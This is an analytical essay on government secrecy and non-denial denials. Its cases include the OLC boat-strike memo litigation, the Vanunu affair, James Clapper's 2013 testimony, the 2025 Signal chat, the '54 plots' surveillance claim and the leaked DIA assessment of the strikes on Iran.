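Officials can also talk about a document while refusing to release it. On September 2, 2025, the US military began attacking boats that the government said were smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. Some 234 people had died by September 2026, according to the lawsuit described in *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026). Three days after the first strikes, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued a memo on the government's authority to carry them out. Many officials referred to the memo in public. Members of Congress could read it, and some criticised its reasoning. When the ACLU and other groups requested it under FOIA, the Justice Department withheld all of it.

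The government admits that the memo exists, so the case is about privilege, the government's right to keep certain kinds of advice confidential, rather than a Glomar response. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Engelmayer (2026) rejected the government's claims of privilege for internal deliberations and for communications between lawyers and clients on September 30. He found that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its "working law", and an agency cannot apply a body of law while keeping it secret.

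The judge left open whether a privilege for communications with the president still protected the memo. The government could have lost that privilege by circulating the memo beyond the president's close advisers, for example to tell commanders what they were allowed to do. The Defense Department's top lawyer had sworn that only people with a "need to know" had seen the department's copy. But the judge wrote that a commander's need to know the limits of his authority "does not make him a presidential adviser", as quoted in ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026).

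Judge Engelmayer ordered the government to give him a sworn list, in private if it wished, of everyone who had had access to the memo. The government asked him to withdraw the order, and on October 27 he refused. He pointed out that if the government's account was true, the list offered it a "straightforward path to victory". By then the government had given him the memo to read in private, but the public still could not see it.

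### Suing over a secret that everyone knows

A victim's access to court can also depend on whether the government has acknowledged a fact or the press has only reported it. In 2002, the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian it believed was a senior al-Qaeda figure. The press had reported for years on a secret CIA prison in Poland when the European Court of Human Rights found in 2014 that the agency had held him there. Zubaydah wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation.

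In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the US Supreme Court blocked testimony from former CIA contractors about a secret prison. It relied on the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court when its release would harm national security. The court reasoned that the contractors had played such a central part in the events that their words would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself". Foreign intelligence services might then stop trusting the CIA to keep their cooperation confidential. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented because he thought the prison's location was no longer a secret and the government was protecting itself from embarrassment.

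Like anyone who sues in a federal court, opponents of secret surveillance must also show that the defendant has harmed them or is about to, a requirement known as standing. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations often spoke to people whom the NSA might target, so they challenged a 2008 law that let the agency collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (February 2013) the Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four because they could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their conversations, or that interception was "certainly impending". Only the government knew whether the NSA had done so or was about to, and that information was classified.

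Less than four months later, Snowden leaked the phone-records order, which was addressed to a Verizon subsidiary, and the government confirmed that it was genuine. The ACLU, a customer of that subsidiary, sued within a week. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that the ACLU had standing, because the government had collected its records, and that the programme was unlawful.

The acknowledgment did not help Larry Klayman, a conservative activist who had won a similar case before a trial judge in Washington. The government had confirmed only the order to the Verizon subsidiary that served businesses, and Klayman was a Verizon Wireless customer. In August 2015 an appeals court set aside his victory, largely because he had not proved that the NSA collected Verizon Wireless records.

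People who suspect that the NSA has collected their communications can rarely use FOIA to find out. In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), Judge Millett let six agencies refuse to say whether they had certain surveillance records on 48 current or former members of the congressional intelligence committees. The NSA made the familiar argument that it must respond to such requests consistently.

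Even a plaintiff with good evidence can lose. In 2021 a federal appeals court in Virginia dismissed a lawsuit in which the foundation behind Wikipedia challenged a surveillance programme that the government had officially acknowledged. The judges accepted that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to proceed, but ruled that the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. Refusing to confirm a leak can therefore still protect a government in court, because a plaintiff needs proof and the government controls most of it.

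### Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel has used the same approach to protect its diplomacy. Its leaders have said since the 1960s that the country will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, a phrase that leaves open whether Israel has them.

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona, where an underground plant produced plutonium for weapons. Before he left in 1985, he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs. The following year in Sydney, he told his story to Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist, who offered it to newspapers. The *Sunday Times* of London sent a reporter to Australia and flew Vanunu to Britain in September 1986. Before publishing, the paper had Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked on British nuclear weapons, question Vanunu at length.

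Guerrero feared that the paper would cut him out, so he took the story and some of the photographs to a rival, the *Sunday Mirror*. On September 28 the *Mirror* printed Vanunu's picture under the headline "The Strange Case of Israel and the Nuclear Conman" and treated his story as a likely hoax. The American journalist Seymour Hersh later alleged that the *Mirror*'s owner, Robert Maxwell, and one of his editors had helped Israeli intelligence against Vanunu, which both men denied. The article cast doubt on Vanunu a week before readers could see his evidence.

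By then an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had befriended Vanunu in London under the name Cindy. On September 30 she persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. The *Sunday Times* published his account on October 5 without knowing where he was. The paper's experts estimated that Israel had made between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought.

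The Israeli government did not admit to holding Vanunu until November. It also truthfully denied kidnapping him on British soil, since its agents had seized him in Italy. In December, on the way to court, Vanunu wrote on his palm that he had been "hijacked" in Rome and pressed it against the police van's window for photographers to see.

The charges against Vanunu, which included treason and espionage, convinced many remaining sceptics that his story was true. But the judges heard the case behind closed doors, so prosecutors could describe the damage he had done without publicly admitting that Israel had nuclear weapons. The court convicted him in March 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

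Despite Israel's silence, foreign governments and weapons experts took Vanunu's photographs as strong evidence of a large nuclear arsenal. The silence was still useful to Israel because Arab governments did not have to respond to a declared nuclear power next door. American presidents could also keep sending aid to Israel while opposing the spread of nuclear weapons elsewhere.

Israel kept the policy even after a slip by its prime minister. In December 2006 Ehud Olmert told a German television interviewer that Iran wanted nuclear weapons "like America, France, Israel, Russia". His office said that he had not meant to say Israel had any, and other governments did not pursue the matter. Israel had released Vanunu in April 2004, but it barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission. Officials argued that he still knew secrets about Dimona that he had not revealed.

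## Denials that prove false: James Clapper's 2013 testimony and later cases

In March 2013, James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, answered "no" to a direct question about the NSA. Twelve weeks later, a leaked court order showed that his answer was false. Israel's leaders, by contrast, had chosen a phrase vague enough that Vanunu's photographs did not disprove it. Most of the people involved in the Clapper case have since given their own accounts, which largely agree on what he said and what his office did next but differ on the reasons.

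### The hearing and the call afterwards

On March 12, 2013, the Senate Intelligence Committee held its annual public hearing on threats to the United States. According to the hearing record, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2013), the chair, Dianne Feinstein, asked senators to "refrain from asking questions here that have classified answers" because a closed session would follow. Clapper said he had serious reservations about taking questions in public, because officials could check a prepared statement for secrets but not an answer given on the spot. He said that if he asked to leave a subject for the closed session, it would be "not to evade, but rather to protect" sources and methods.

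Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the committee, had sent his question to Clapper's office the day before. Wyden already knew about the bulk collection of phone records but could not mention it in public. He began by citing Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, who had told a conference the previous summer that the claim that the agency had "dossiers" on millions of people was "completely false". Wyden said he didn't really know what a dossier was in this context. He asked Clapper for a yes or no answer on whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" about Americans in the millions or hundreds of millions.

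Clapper replied, "No, sir." Wyden asked, "It does not?" Clapper then said, "Not wittingly," and added that in some cases the agency could "inadvertently, perhaps," collect such data. The exchange drew almost no reaction at the time, according to *James Clapper’s testimony one year later*, a retrospective for the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Contorno, 2014).

A member of Wyden's staff rang Clapper's office on a secure line soon after the hearing, according to a *Guardian* report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles. Robert Litt, Clapper's general counsel, later wrote in a letter to the *New York Times*, reprinted in Lawfare's *From IC On The Record* (2014), that several days after the hearing he told a Wyden staffer that Clapper recognised his testimony was inaccurate, but that nobody could correct it publicly because the programme was classified. Wyden's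 spokesman was more critical, saying in CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data* that Clapper's staff "refused to correct the public record when given the opportunity".

### Explanations after the leak

The *Guardian* published the phone-records order on June 5. Texas Public Radio (2013) reported that Snowden said Clapper's statements helped motivate him to reveal the programmes. But he had contacted journalists before the hearing, so the testimony can't have been his initial reason for doing so.

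Clapper at first stood by his answer. On June 6 he told the *National Journal* he had meant that the NSA does not "voyeuristically pore through U.S. citizens' emails". Contorno pointed out that Clapper had not mentioned emails in March.

Two days later Clapper gave NBC an interview, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the transcript. He compared Wyden's question to asking a man when he will stop beating his wife, because neither "yes" nor "no" would be a fair reply. He said he had therefore answered in "the most truthful or least most untruthful manner". He also said that he and Wyden used the word "collection" differently. He compared the world's communications to a huge library. To him, collecting Americans' data meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it, and a list of telephone numbers was more like the catalogue numbers on the spines.

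On June 11, Senator Ron Wyden disclosed in his office's *Wyden Statement Responding to Director Clapper’s Statements About Collection on Americans* (2013) that Clapper's office had received the question a day early and had turned down a chance to amend the answer.

In a letter to Feinstein dated June 21, Clapper (2013) then gave a different account, calling his response "clearly erroneous" and apologising. He wrote that Wyden's mention of dossiers had made him think about the content of communications, particularly Section 702, the law under which the NSA targets foreigners abroad and picks up some Americans' messages in the process. The government had just spent a year persuading Congress to renew that law. He "simply didn't think of" Section 215, the basis for collecting phone records. His office released the letter on July 2, according to Roll Call's *Clapper Apologizes for ‘Erroneous’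 Testimony to Congress*.

Litt added in January 2014 that the question had reached the office but Clapper had not seen it. Techdirt's *Latest Explanation For James Clapper Lying About 'Essential' NSA Spy Program* quotes Litt telling a panel in 2015 that Clapper had "absolutely forgotten" the phone-records programme. Clapper has kept to this version, telling CNN in 2019, "I didn't lie, I made a big mistake," as The Washington Times reported.

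### A lie, a mistake or an impossible question

Clapper's claim that he misunderstood the question is more plausible than his critics usually allow. "Not wittingly" and "inadvertently" fit Section 702, under which the NSA collects Americans' messages incidentally, but not the phone records, which it deliberately obtained in bulk. Someone lying about the phone records had little reason to add those qualifiers, though Clapper may have been hedging once Wyden pressed him. Litt also argued that lying would have been irrational, since every member of the committee knew about the programme.

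The NBC interview is the main evidence against this account. On June 8 Clapper said he had been thinking about the difference between the catalogue numbers and the books. To draw that distinction during the hearing, he must have had metadata in mind. Two weeks later he wrote that he had not thought of the metadata programme. The two accounts conflict unless in June he was defending his answer rather than recalling how he came to give it. His use of the words "in retrospect" gives that reading some support. Techdirt also argued that a programme officials were calling crucial to public safety would be hard to forget.

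We can probably never settle what Clapper had in mind when he answered. A misunderstanding could explain his answer, but not why it went uncorrected for the next twelve weeks. Litt has said that he went to Clapper after the hearing and told him he was wrong. After that, officials let the false answer stand. Wyden, who did not find the misunderstanding credible, told Contorno that he was more troubled by the "conscious and deliberate decision not to correct the record". Clapper wrote in his letter that when he makes a mistake, "I correct it", but he corrected this one in public only after Snowden had exposed it. Litt conceded in 2015 that he had been wrong not to send the committee a correction.

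Litt's argument about motive also leaves out the public watching the hearing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, the government secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood agreed that Clapper could not have meant to deceive senators who already knew the truth. If Clapper lied, he lied to the public. But the committee's members knew his answer was false and said nothing until the leak. In Aftergood's view, they made the same choice that people accuse Clapper of making, putting secrecy ahead of an honest public record, and unlike Clapper they never apologised.

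Feinstein's public defence of Clapper supports this. On June 9, after the leak, ABC's George Stephanopoulos asked her to reconcile Clapper's testimony with the news. She said there was "no more direct or honest person" than Clapper and suggested that he could have misunderstood the question, according to a compilation of official statements published by Common Dreams (2013).

Others blame Wyden. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA who had also led US counterintelligence policy, argued in *Dishonor in High Places* (2013) that the senator had deliberately put Clapper in an impossible position. He thought Clapper could only lie, dodge, break his oath of secrecy or ask for a closed session, which would have given away the secret. Brenner wrote that if Wyden felt so strongly, he could have proposed a law against bulk collection or disclosed the programme himself on the Senate floor,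 where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. Wyden replied to this kind of criticism that he would not be doing his job if intelligence leaders could say one thing in public and another in private.

Brenner compared Clapper with Richard Helms, who testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1973, just after leaving his job as director of the CIA. Senator Stuart Symington asked whether the CIA had tried to overthrow the government of Chile or passed money to opponents of its president, Salvador Allende. Helms said no to both. Symington knew from another committee that the answers were false. Helms later pleaded no contest to a charge of failing to testify fully, and received a $2,000 fine and a suspended sentence. Unlike Clapper, Helms was under oath. He was also testifying to a committee that did not oversee the CIA, so he could mislead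 other senators as well as the public.

### Why nobody charged Clapper

The legal commentary site Verdict (2013) reviewed the three main statutes a prosecutor could have used, which cover perjury, obstruction of Congress and false statements. Each requires proof of the witness's state of mind, so a witness who gives a wrong answer through confusion or faulty memory has not committed perjury. Fewer than a dozen people had been successfully prosecuted for false testimony to Congress in seventy years.

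Verdict treated Clapper's "least untruthful" remark as almost a confession, but predicted that he would not be charged because he was on good terms with most of Congress. Four days later his office released the letter, and its innocent explanation would have made intent harder to prove. Another obstacle to a perjury charge was that, according to Brenner, Clapper was not under oath. The hearing record shows no oath before his opening statement, though the law on false statements does not require one.

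The five-year time limit on two of the possible charges ran out in March 2018. The Washington Examiner asked the Justice Department about the case for *James Clapper avoids charges for ‘clearly erroneous’ surveillance testimony* and got no comment. Mark Zaid, a defence lawyer, told the paper he thought Clapper could have argued that he did not lie to Congress because the committee already knew the answer. Jesselyn Radack, a defence lawyer who represented Snowden, said the outcome showed that powerful officials could lie with impunity while people who revealed the truth went to prison.

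Clapper kept his job until 2017. The White House said in June 2013 that President Obama thought Clapper's answers to Congress had been "straight and direct". Obama later said that Clapper should have been more careful but had been "caught between a rock and a hard place".

### What Clapper could have said

Clapper could have offered to answer in the closed session. Elizabeth Goitein, a national security lawyer at New York University's Brennan Center for Justice, told Contorno that intelligence officials often do this. Clapper had defended the practice in his opening remarks, and Wyden recalled that Clapper had declined other questions that day. But Bob Turner of the University of Virginia thought anyone watching, including enemies, would have taken that to mean "yes, but I wish you wouldn't ask".

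Turner and Goitein can both be right. As with a Glomar response, a refusal to answer reveals nothing only if officials refuse whatever the truth is, and the NSA had not done so consistently. Alexander had flatly denied the dossiers story a few months earlier, and an agency that collected nothing of the kind would have been eager to say so again. A refusal from Clapper would therefore have given viewers some reason to suspect that the NSA did collect such information.

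If Clapper had refused to answer, an attentive viewer might have guessed that the NSA held some kind of data on many Americans, but not that it held phone records, nor which companies supplied them or which law it relied on. He could have revealed even less by refusing in general terms, for example by saying that he never discusses in public what the NSA does or does not collect. Such an answer would also have remained true after June 5.

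Clapper and the committee had other options. Wyden said he would not have asked the question if Clapper's staff had told him beforehand not to. After the hearing, Clapper could have sent the committee a classified correction. Aftergood's article suggested that the committee could have announced that the hearing record contained errors, without saying which statements were wrong. Reporters would have searched the transcript for the errors, but the announcement would have warned the public not to rely on it.

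### How a true sentence can work as a denial

A non-denial denial usually depends on a word that the speaker uses more narrowly than the audience does, or on a qualifying phrase that few people notice. Surveillance officials had many such words and phrases. The examples below are simplified, but the differences they show between what officials meant and what audiences understood are real.

| Official wording | What most people hear | What can still be true |
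|---|---|---|
| "We don't **collect** Americans' data" | The NSA doesn't have it | The NSA has stored it but nobody has read it |
| "Not **wittingly**" | It doesn't happen | It happens as an expected by-product of spying on foreigners |
| "We don't record calls **under this program**" | Nobody records calls | The NSA records calls under another programme |

The phrase "under this program" was especially useful in 2013. Officials could truthfully say that nobody was listening to calls under the Section 215 program, because the NSA obtained no conversations through it. Their statement did not cover Section 702, under which the NSA did collect the content of communications, including some of Americans'.

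Officials can also deny something more extreme than anyone has alleged. In the NBC interview, Clapper called it "absurd" to think that the agency was trolling through everyone's emails or listening to everyone's calls, but the *Guardian*'s story was about records of who had called whom.

The word "dossier" was vague enough for Alexander's denial to be true in some sense, so Wyden asked about "any type of data at all" instead. Clapper's reply therefore fails as a non-denial denial. He might have been able to defend a statement he had drafted himself by giving "collect" a special meaning, but that could not justify answering "no" to a question about every type of data. Clapper seems to have seen the weakness, since he admitted that some people would call his distinction "too cute by half".

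Officials can word an admission in the same way. On June 24, 2013, Wyden and Udall (2013), who both sat on the committee, wrote to Alexander that an NSA fact sheet contained an inaccurate statement about Section 702. Alexander (2013) replied that the fact sheet "could have more precisely described" the rules. A reader could take that as an admission of error or as a criticism of the wording.

### The Signal group chat

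Clapper's denial stood for twelve weeks because everyone who could disprove it had to keep the information secret. By contrast, in March 2025, senior Trump administration officials issued denials about messages that a journalist already had on his phone.

Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, to a group chat on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The other members included Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Tulsi Gabbard, who now held Clapper's old job. They were discussing air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The strikes began on March 15. Goldberg published his account on March 24 but left out the operational details because he thought publishing them could put Americans at risk.

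A National Security Council spokesman said the same day that the messages appeared to be authentic. Hegseth disputed what they contained, telling reporters, "Nobody was texting war plans," and accused Goldberg of peddling hoaxes.

The next day Gabbard and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, testified at the same annual Senate Intelligence Committee hearing where Clapper had testified twelve years earlier. Gabbard said nobody had shared classified material in the chat. Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether it had included information on weapons packages, targets or timing. Ratcliffe said he was not aware of any, and Gabbard gave the same answer.

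These denials gave *The Atlantic* a reason to publish the messages it had held back. If the messages contained nothing classified, the administration could hardly argue that printing them would endanger anyone. When the magazine asked officials whether they objected, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, repeated that the chat contained no classified information but said this did not mean the White House wanted the messages released.

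*The Atlantic* printed the messages on March 26. At 11:44 on the morning of the attack, Hegseth had written that the first F-18s would take off at 12:15, that the first strikes could begin at 1:45 and that drones would hit their targets at 2:15. Anyone who had passed this to the Houthis would have given them about two hours' warning.

The officials then fell back on narrower claims. Leavitt said the magazine had conceded the point because its new headline said "attack plans" instead of "war plans". Hegseth listed things the messages did not contain, such as unit names and aircraft routes. He was right about much of the list, but launch times had been the main concern. Gabbard told a House committee that her answer the day before had reflected what she could remember.

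The claim that nothing was classified has lasted longest. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that Hegseth had sent, hours in advance, the number of crewed aircraft and the times of their strikes over hostile territory. The details matched an email that the military had marked secret. The inspector general concluded that Hegseth had put the mission and its pilots at risk, and had broken a rule against conducting official business on a personal phone with an unapproved app. But as head of the department Hegseth had the power to decide whether its information needed to be classified, and the inspector general did not find that he had exceeded it. Hegseth called this a total exoneration. An official with that power can make "it wasn't classified" true by deciding that the information doesn't need to be classified, so the public can't judge from that claim whether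 the message was dangerous.

### The second strike on September 2

The first of the boat strikes, on September 2, 2025, killed 11 people. On November 28 the *Washington Post* reported that the first missile had left two men clinging to the wreckage and that a second strike had killed them. It also reported, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the operation, that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Both allegations were serious because shooting at shipwrecked people who can no longer fight is a clear war crime.

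The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the entire narrative was false. Hegseth called the reporting fabricated. On November 30 Trump told reporters that Hegseth had denied giving such an order. Trump said he believed Hegseth and would not have wanted a second strike himself.

On December 1, three days after the story appeared, Leavitt confirmed the second strike. She said that Admiral Frank Bradley, the commander of the operation, had ordered it lawfully and under authority from Hegseth. Hegseth said the next day that he had watched the first strike live but had left for another meeting before the second. On December 4, Bradley privately showed senior members of Congress a video of the attack.

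| The *Post*'s report | Official reply before December 1 | Position after Bradley's briefings |
|---|---|---|
| A second strike killed two survivors | Part of a "narrative" that Parnell called entirely false | Confirmed by the White House, and visible on the video |
| Hegseth had ordered the military to kill everybody | Denied by Hegseth, according to Trump | Bradley denied it too, according to members of both parties |

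The video did not settle whether the second strike was legal. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said he saw two men trying to turn a boat full of drugs upright so that they could carry on, while Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said he saw two men in clear distress with no way of moving.

The denial was probably right about the order, or at least nobody has publicly produced evidence for the words the *Post* reported. But Parnell had rejected the whole story, including the second strike, which the White House confirmed three days later. Officials could have acknowledged that strike at the outset and denied only that Hegseth had ordered the deaths of survivors. The admission would have been damaging, but it would have left the accurate part of their denial more credible.

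How long these denials lasted depended on who could get the evidence, and had little to do with how convincing they were. Clapper's lasted until someone broke the law by leaking documents that disproved it. Goldberg could disprove the claims about the Signal chat in two days because he had the messages. The *Post* had only its sources' word, but the military had a video, and the Republican chairmen of both armed services committees had promised to investigate, so officials could expect Congress to see the video.

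### What an exposed denial does to the next one

Two political scientists, Wang and Huang, used survey experiments in China to test the effect of an exposed denial. Big Think's *Study*, a news article about their work, opens with the case of Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor who warned colleagues in late 2019 about an outbreak resembling SARS. Police made him sign a statement that his warning was false. He died of COVID-19 in early February 2020, and the government later declared him a martyr.

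Wang and Huang chose a much less emotional subject, a rumour about the government's policy on registering cars. One group of participants read only the rumour. Another also read the government's denial. A third read both and then learned that the rumour had been true. Everyone then said how far they believed the rumour, and the two groups that had read the denial also rated how well the government handled car registration.

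Participants who had no reason to doubt the denial believed the rumour less than those who had read the rumour alone. When participants learned the truth, they believed the rumour more and the denial less, and they were slightly less satisfied with the government.

Three weeks later the researchers showed another rumour and denial to the participants who had learned that the first denial was false, and to a group of newcomers. The returning participants were much less likely than the newcomers to believe the new denial, and they were less satisfied with the government. The three-week gap matters because the effect of a single persuasive message, such as an attack advertisement, often fades within days.

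Bayes' theorem shows why a reader should give less weight to a government's denials after one proves false. Suppose she thinks a story is 50% likely to be true and believes that the government denies every false story and 10% of true ones. A denial then lowers her estimate to about 9%. If she catches the government in a lie and decides that it denies half of all true stories, the same denial lowers her estimate only to 33%. If she concludes that it denies everything, a denial leaves her estimate at 50%.

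The follow-up result is weaker evidence than the first. Participants were not randomly assigned to the returning and new groups, and people who agree to a second survey may differ from those taking their first. The returning group had also already answered questions about rumours and denials, which may have made them more suspicious. The researchers thought that the exposure of a false denial was unusually memorable in China, where independent journalists and fact-checkers rarely get to prove the government wrong. Americans regularly see officials contradicted, and many decide whom to believe by party.

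Clapper's later career suggests that the penalty for a false denial can be small for an individual. In March 2017 he denied on NBC that there had been any wiretap of Trump or his campaign at Trump Tower. News outlets repeated the denial widely, and the Washington Examiner complained that the interviewer had not reminded viewers of his 2013 testimony. By then Clapper was a critic of Trump, so a different audience was most likely to welcome what he said.

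A truthful denial may not fully repair the damage from a rumour either. In earlier experiments with Chinese internet users, *A War of (Mis)Information* (Huang, 2017) found that rumours reduced trust in the government. Official rebuttals generally made people believe the rumours less, but often failed to restore that trust unless the government offered strong evidence or was backed by someone the public saw as independent.

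Governments may still gain from a denial that persuades nobody. In *Wedging and Chilling*, Gao and Zhang studied an episode of online activism in China and found that official rebuttals halted the activism without changing what people believed about the facts. They argue that the rebuttals divided the activists and made the official view look dominant, so people who still believed the original claim stopped campaigning about it.

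## Accepting the documents and disputing what they mean

A government that accepts a leaked document as genuine can still dispute what it shows. Officials may say that the programme it describes is lawful and useful, that the document is preliminary or unrepresentative, or that publishing it did the real harm. Unlike Clapper's "no", these claims can be true even if the document is authentic.

### The claim that surveillance stopped 54 plots

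After the government confirmed the phone-records programme in June 2013, officials defended it largely by pointing to its results. On June 18 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House Intelligence Committee that the two leaked programmes had provided "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". According to ProPublica (2013), which traced how the claim spread, he did not define "events". The Defense Department's news article about the hearing, *NSA Chief* (2013), dropped the hedges and stated in its headline that surveillance had stopped more than 50 terror plots. President Obama said in Berlin on June 19 that information from the programmes had averted at least 50 threats and saved lives.

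The following week Alexander (2013), in *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander*, gave the exact figure of 54 cases in which the programmes "contributed to our understanding" and often helped to disrupt plots. Forty-two were plots, and the other 12 involved material support for terrorism, such as sending money. But later in the same speech he said, "We have defended the nation 54 times, and our allies". In July a slide at another of his talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

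Members of Congress went further, defending the more controversial programme, the collection of phone records, with the successes of Section 702, the law for targeting foreigners abroad. Asked about phone records at a town hall meeting, Representative James Lankford said that the programme had interrupted 54 plots in the United States. By Alexander's own figures, only 13 of the cases had any connection to the United States, and the phone records had contributed to only 12. Section 702 had played a role in 53.

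Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, had read the classified list of cases. At a hearing on July 31 he asked the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, how many plots the phone records had been critical to preventing. The committee's transcript, *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security*, shows that Inglis began with 54 cases and ended with one in which the records came close to being critical. In October Leahy asked Alexander whether he agreed that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had some link to the United States. Alexander answered "Yes", according to the committee's record of that hearing, *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2018).

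| Number | What it counted | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Cases to which at least one programme contributed | Alexander, June 2013 |
| 42 | Disrupted plots among those cases | Alexander, June 2013 |
| 13 | Cases with a link to the United States | Inglis, July 2013 |
| 12 | Cases to which the phone records contributed | Inglis, July 2013 |
| 1 | Case that came close to depending on the phone records | Inglis, July 2013 |
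| 0 | Cases involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, January 2014 |

### What the oversight board found in the files

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined each of the 12 cases to see what the phone records had added and whether investigators could have got the same result by a narrower method. In five cases, the records had helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In the other seven, they had added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, nearly always duplicating what the FBI had found itself. The board found no case in which the records had directly helped discover or disrupt a terrorist plot.

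The best-known success was the arrest of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Alexander had said in Baltimore that a search of the phone records linked Zazi to a man in New York, and that this and other information helped the FBI stop the plot. The board found that intercepted emails had exposed the plot. The phone records later supplied a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's associates, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about him and his part in the plot.

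Inglis's single case was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man convicted of sending $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group. The phone records connected his number to one in Somalia that the NSA was already tracking, so the FBI reopened an old investigation of him. Moalin was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to other open investigations.

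Officials had better arguments than the number of plots foiled. At the October hearing, Clapper conceded that officials might be partly to blame for the focus on that number, and he proposed a "peace of mind metric". After the Boston Marathon bombing, for example, investigators had used the records to check whether there was a further plot against New York. The board agreed that ruling out a threat has value, and that an intelligence tool can be useful without stopping an attack by itself. It doubted that this justified collecting nearly everyone's calling records.

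Officials also argued that the programme might have prevented the attacks of September 11, 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was. The board replied that the NSA already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American telephone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a visa to enter the United States and had failed to tell the FBI.

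The board did not dismiss the other programme, Section 702, and Leahy said that the classified list did support its value. The officials' claim that the NSA's surveillance had helped against terrorism was therefore partly right, but it was weakest for the programme that most needed defending.

### The leaked assessment of the strikes on Iran

On June 22, 2025, American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Within hours President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. No intelligence agency had yet released a formal assessment, according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

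The next day the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, issued a classified preliminary assessment, which soon leaked. The strikes had set the programme back by only a few months, according to two people familiar with the assessment (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). The agency judged that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes and that its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were largely intact, according to The Week (2025).

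The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, first called the "alleged 'assessment'" flat-out wrong but also said it was classified top secret, according to NOTUS's *White House Says Leaked U.S. Intelligence on Iran Strikes Is ‘Flat-Out Wrong’*. This came close to denying and confirming the document in the same sentence. The next day's press release, the White House's *CNN Spews Fake News Based on Leaked Low-Confidence Intel* (2025), made the better argument that the analysts had used intelligence from one day after the strikes, had not coordinated with other agencies and had acknowledged gaps in their information. The DIA itself confirmed that the report was preliminary and "low confidence".

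Those were good reasons not to treat the assessment as settled. Low confidence is the lowest of the three levels that American intelligence analysts normally use, and it means the evidence is thin or poorly corroborated. But it does not mean the opposite conclusion is true. The objection that a day's evidence was too little to support "a few months" applies even more to "obliterated", which was based on a few hours' evidence. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, was more careful, saying on the day of the strikes that it was "way too early" to comment on what nuclear capabilities Iran still had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025).

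The press release also quoted outside experts and foreign officials, most of whom described damage short of obliteration. The head of the Israeli military said the programme had been set back "by years", and an Iranian spokesman said the installations were "badly damaged". Israel's atomic energy commission estimated a delay of many years, which could last indefinitely if Iran did not access nuclear material. That condition was in doubt because the DIA had reported that some of the uranium had been moved.

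Later evidence supports the White House on the damage to the enrichment plants. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its capacity (Hall and Schneid, 2026). Her spoken statement was weaker, telling senators that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage" (Al-Monitor, 2026). When Democrats asked about the difference, she stood by the written version and said she had left it out for lack of time (Jewish Insider, 2026).

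By then the United States was at war with Iran again, and the earlier claim of success had become awkward. Trump had cited Iran's nuclear ambitions as a major reason for going to war in February 2026, but he still insisted that the 2025 strikes had obliterated its nuclear programme.

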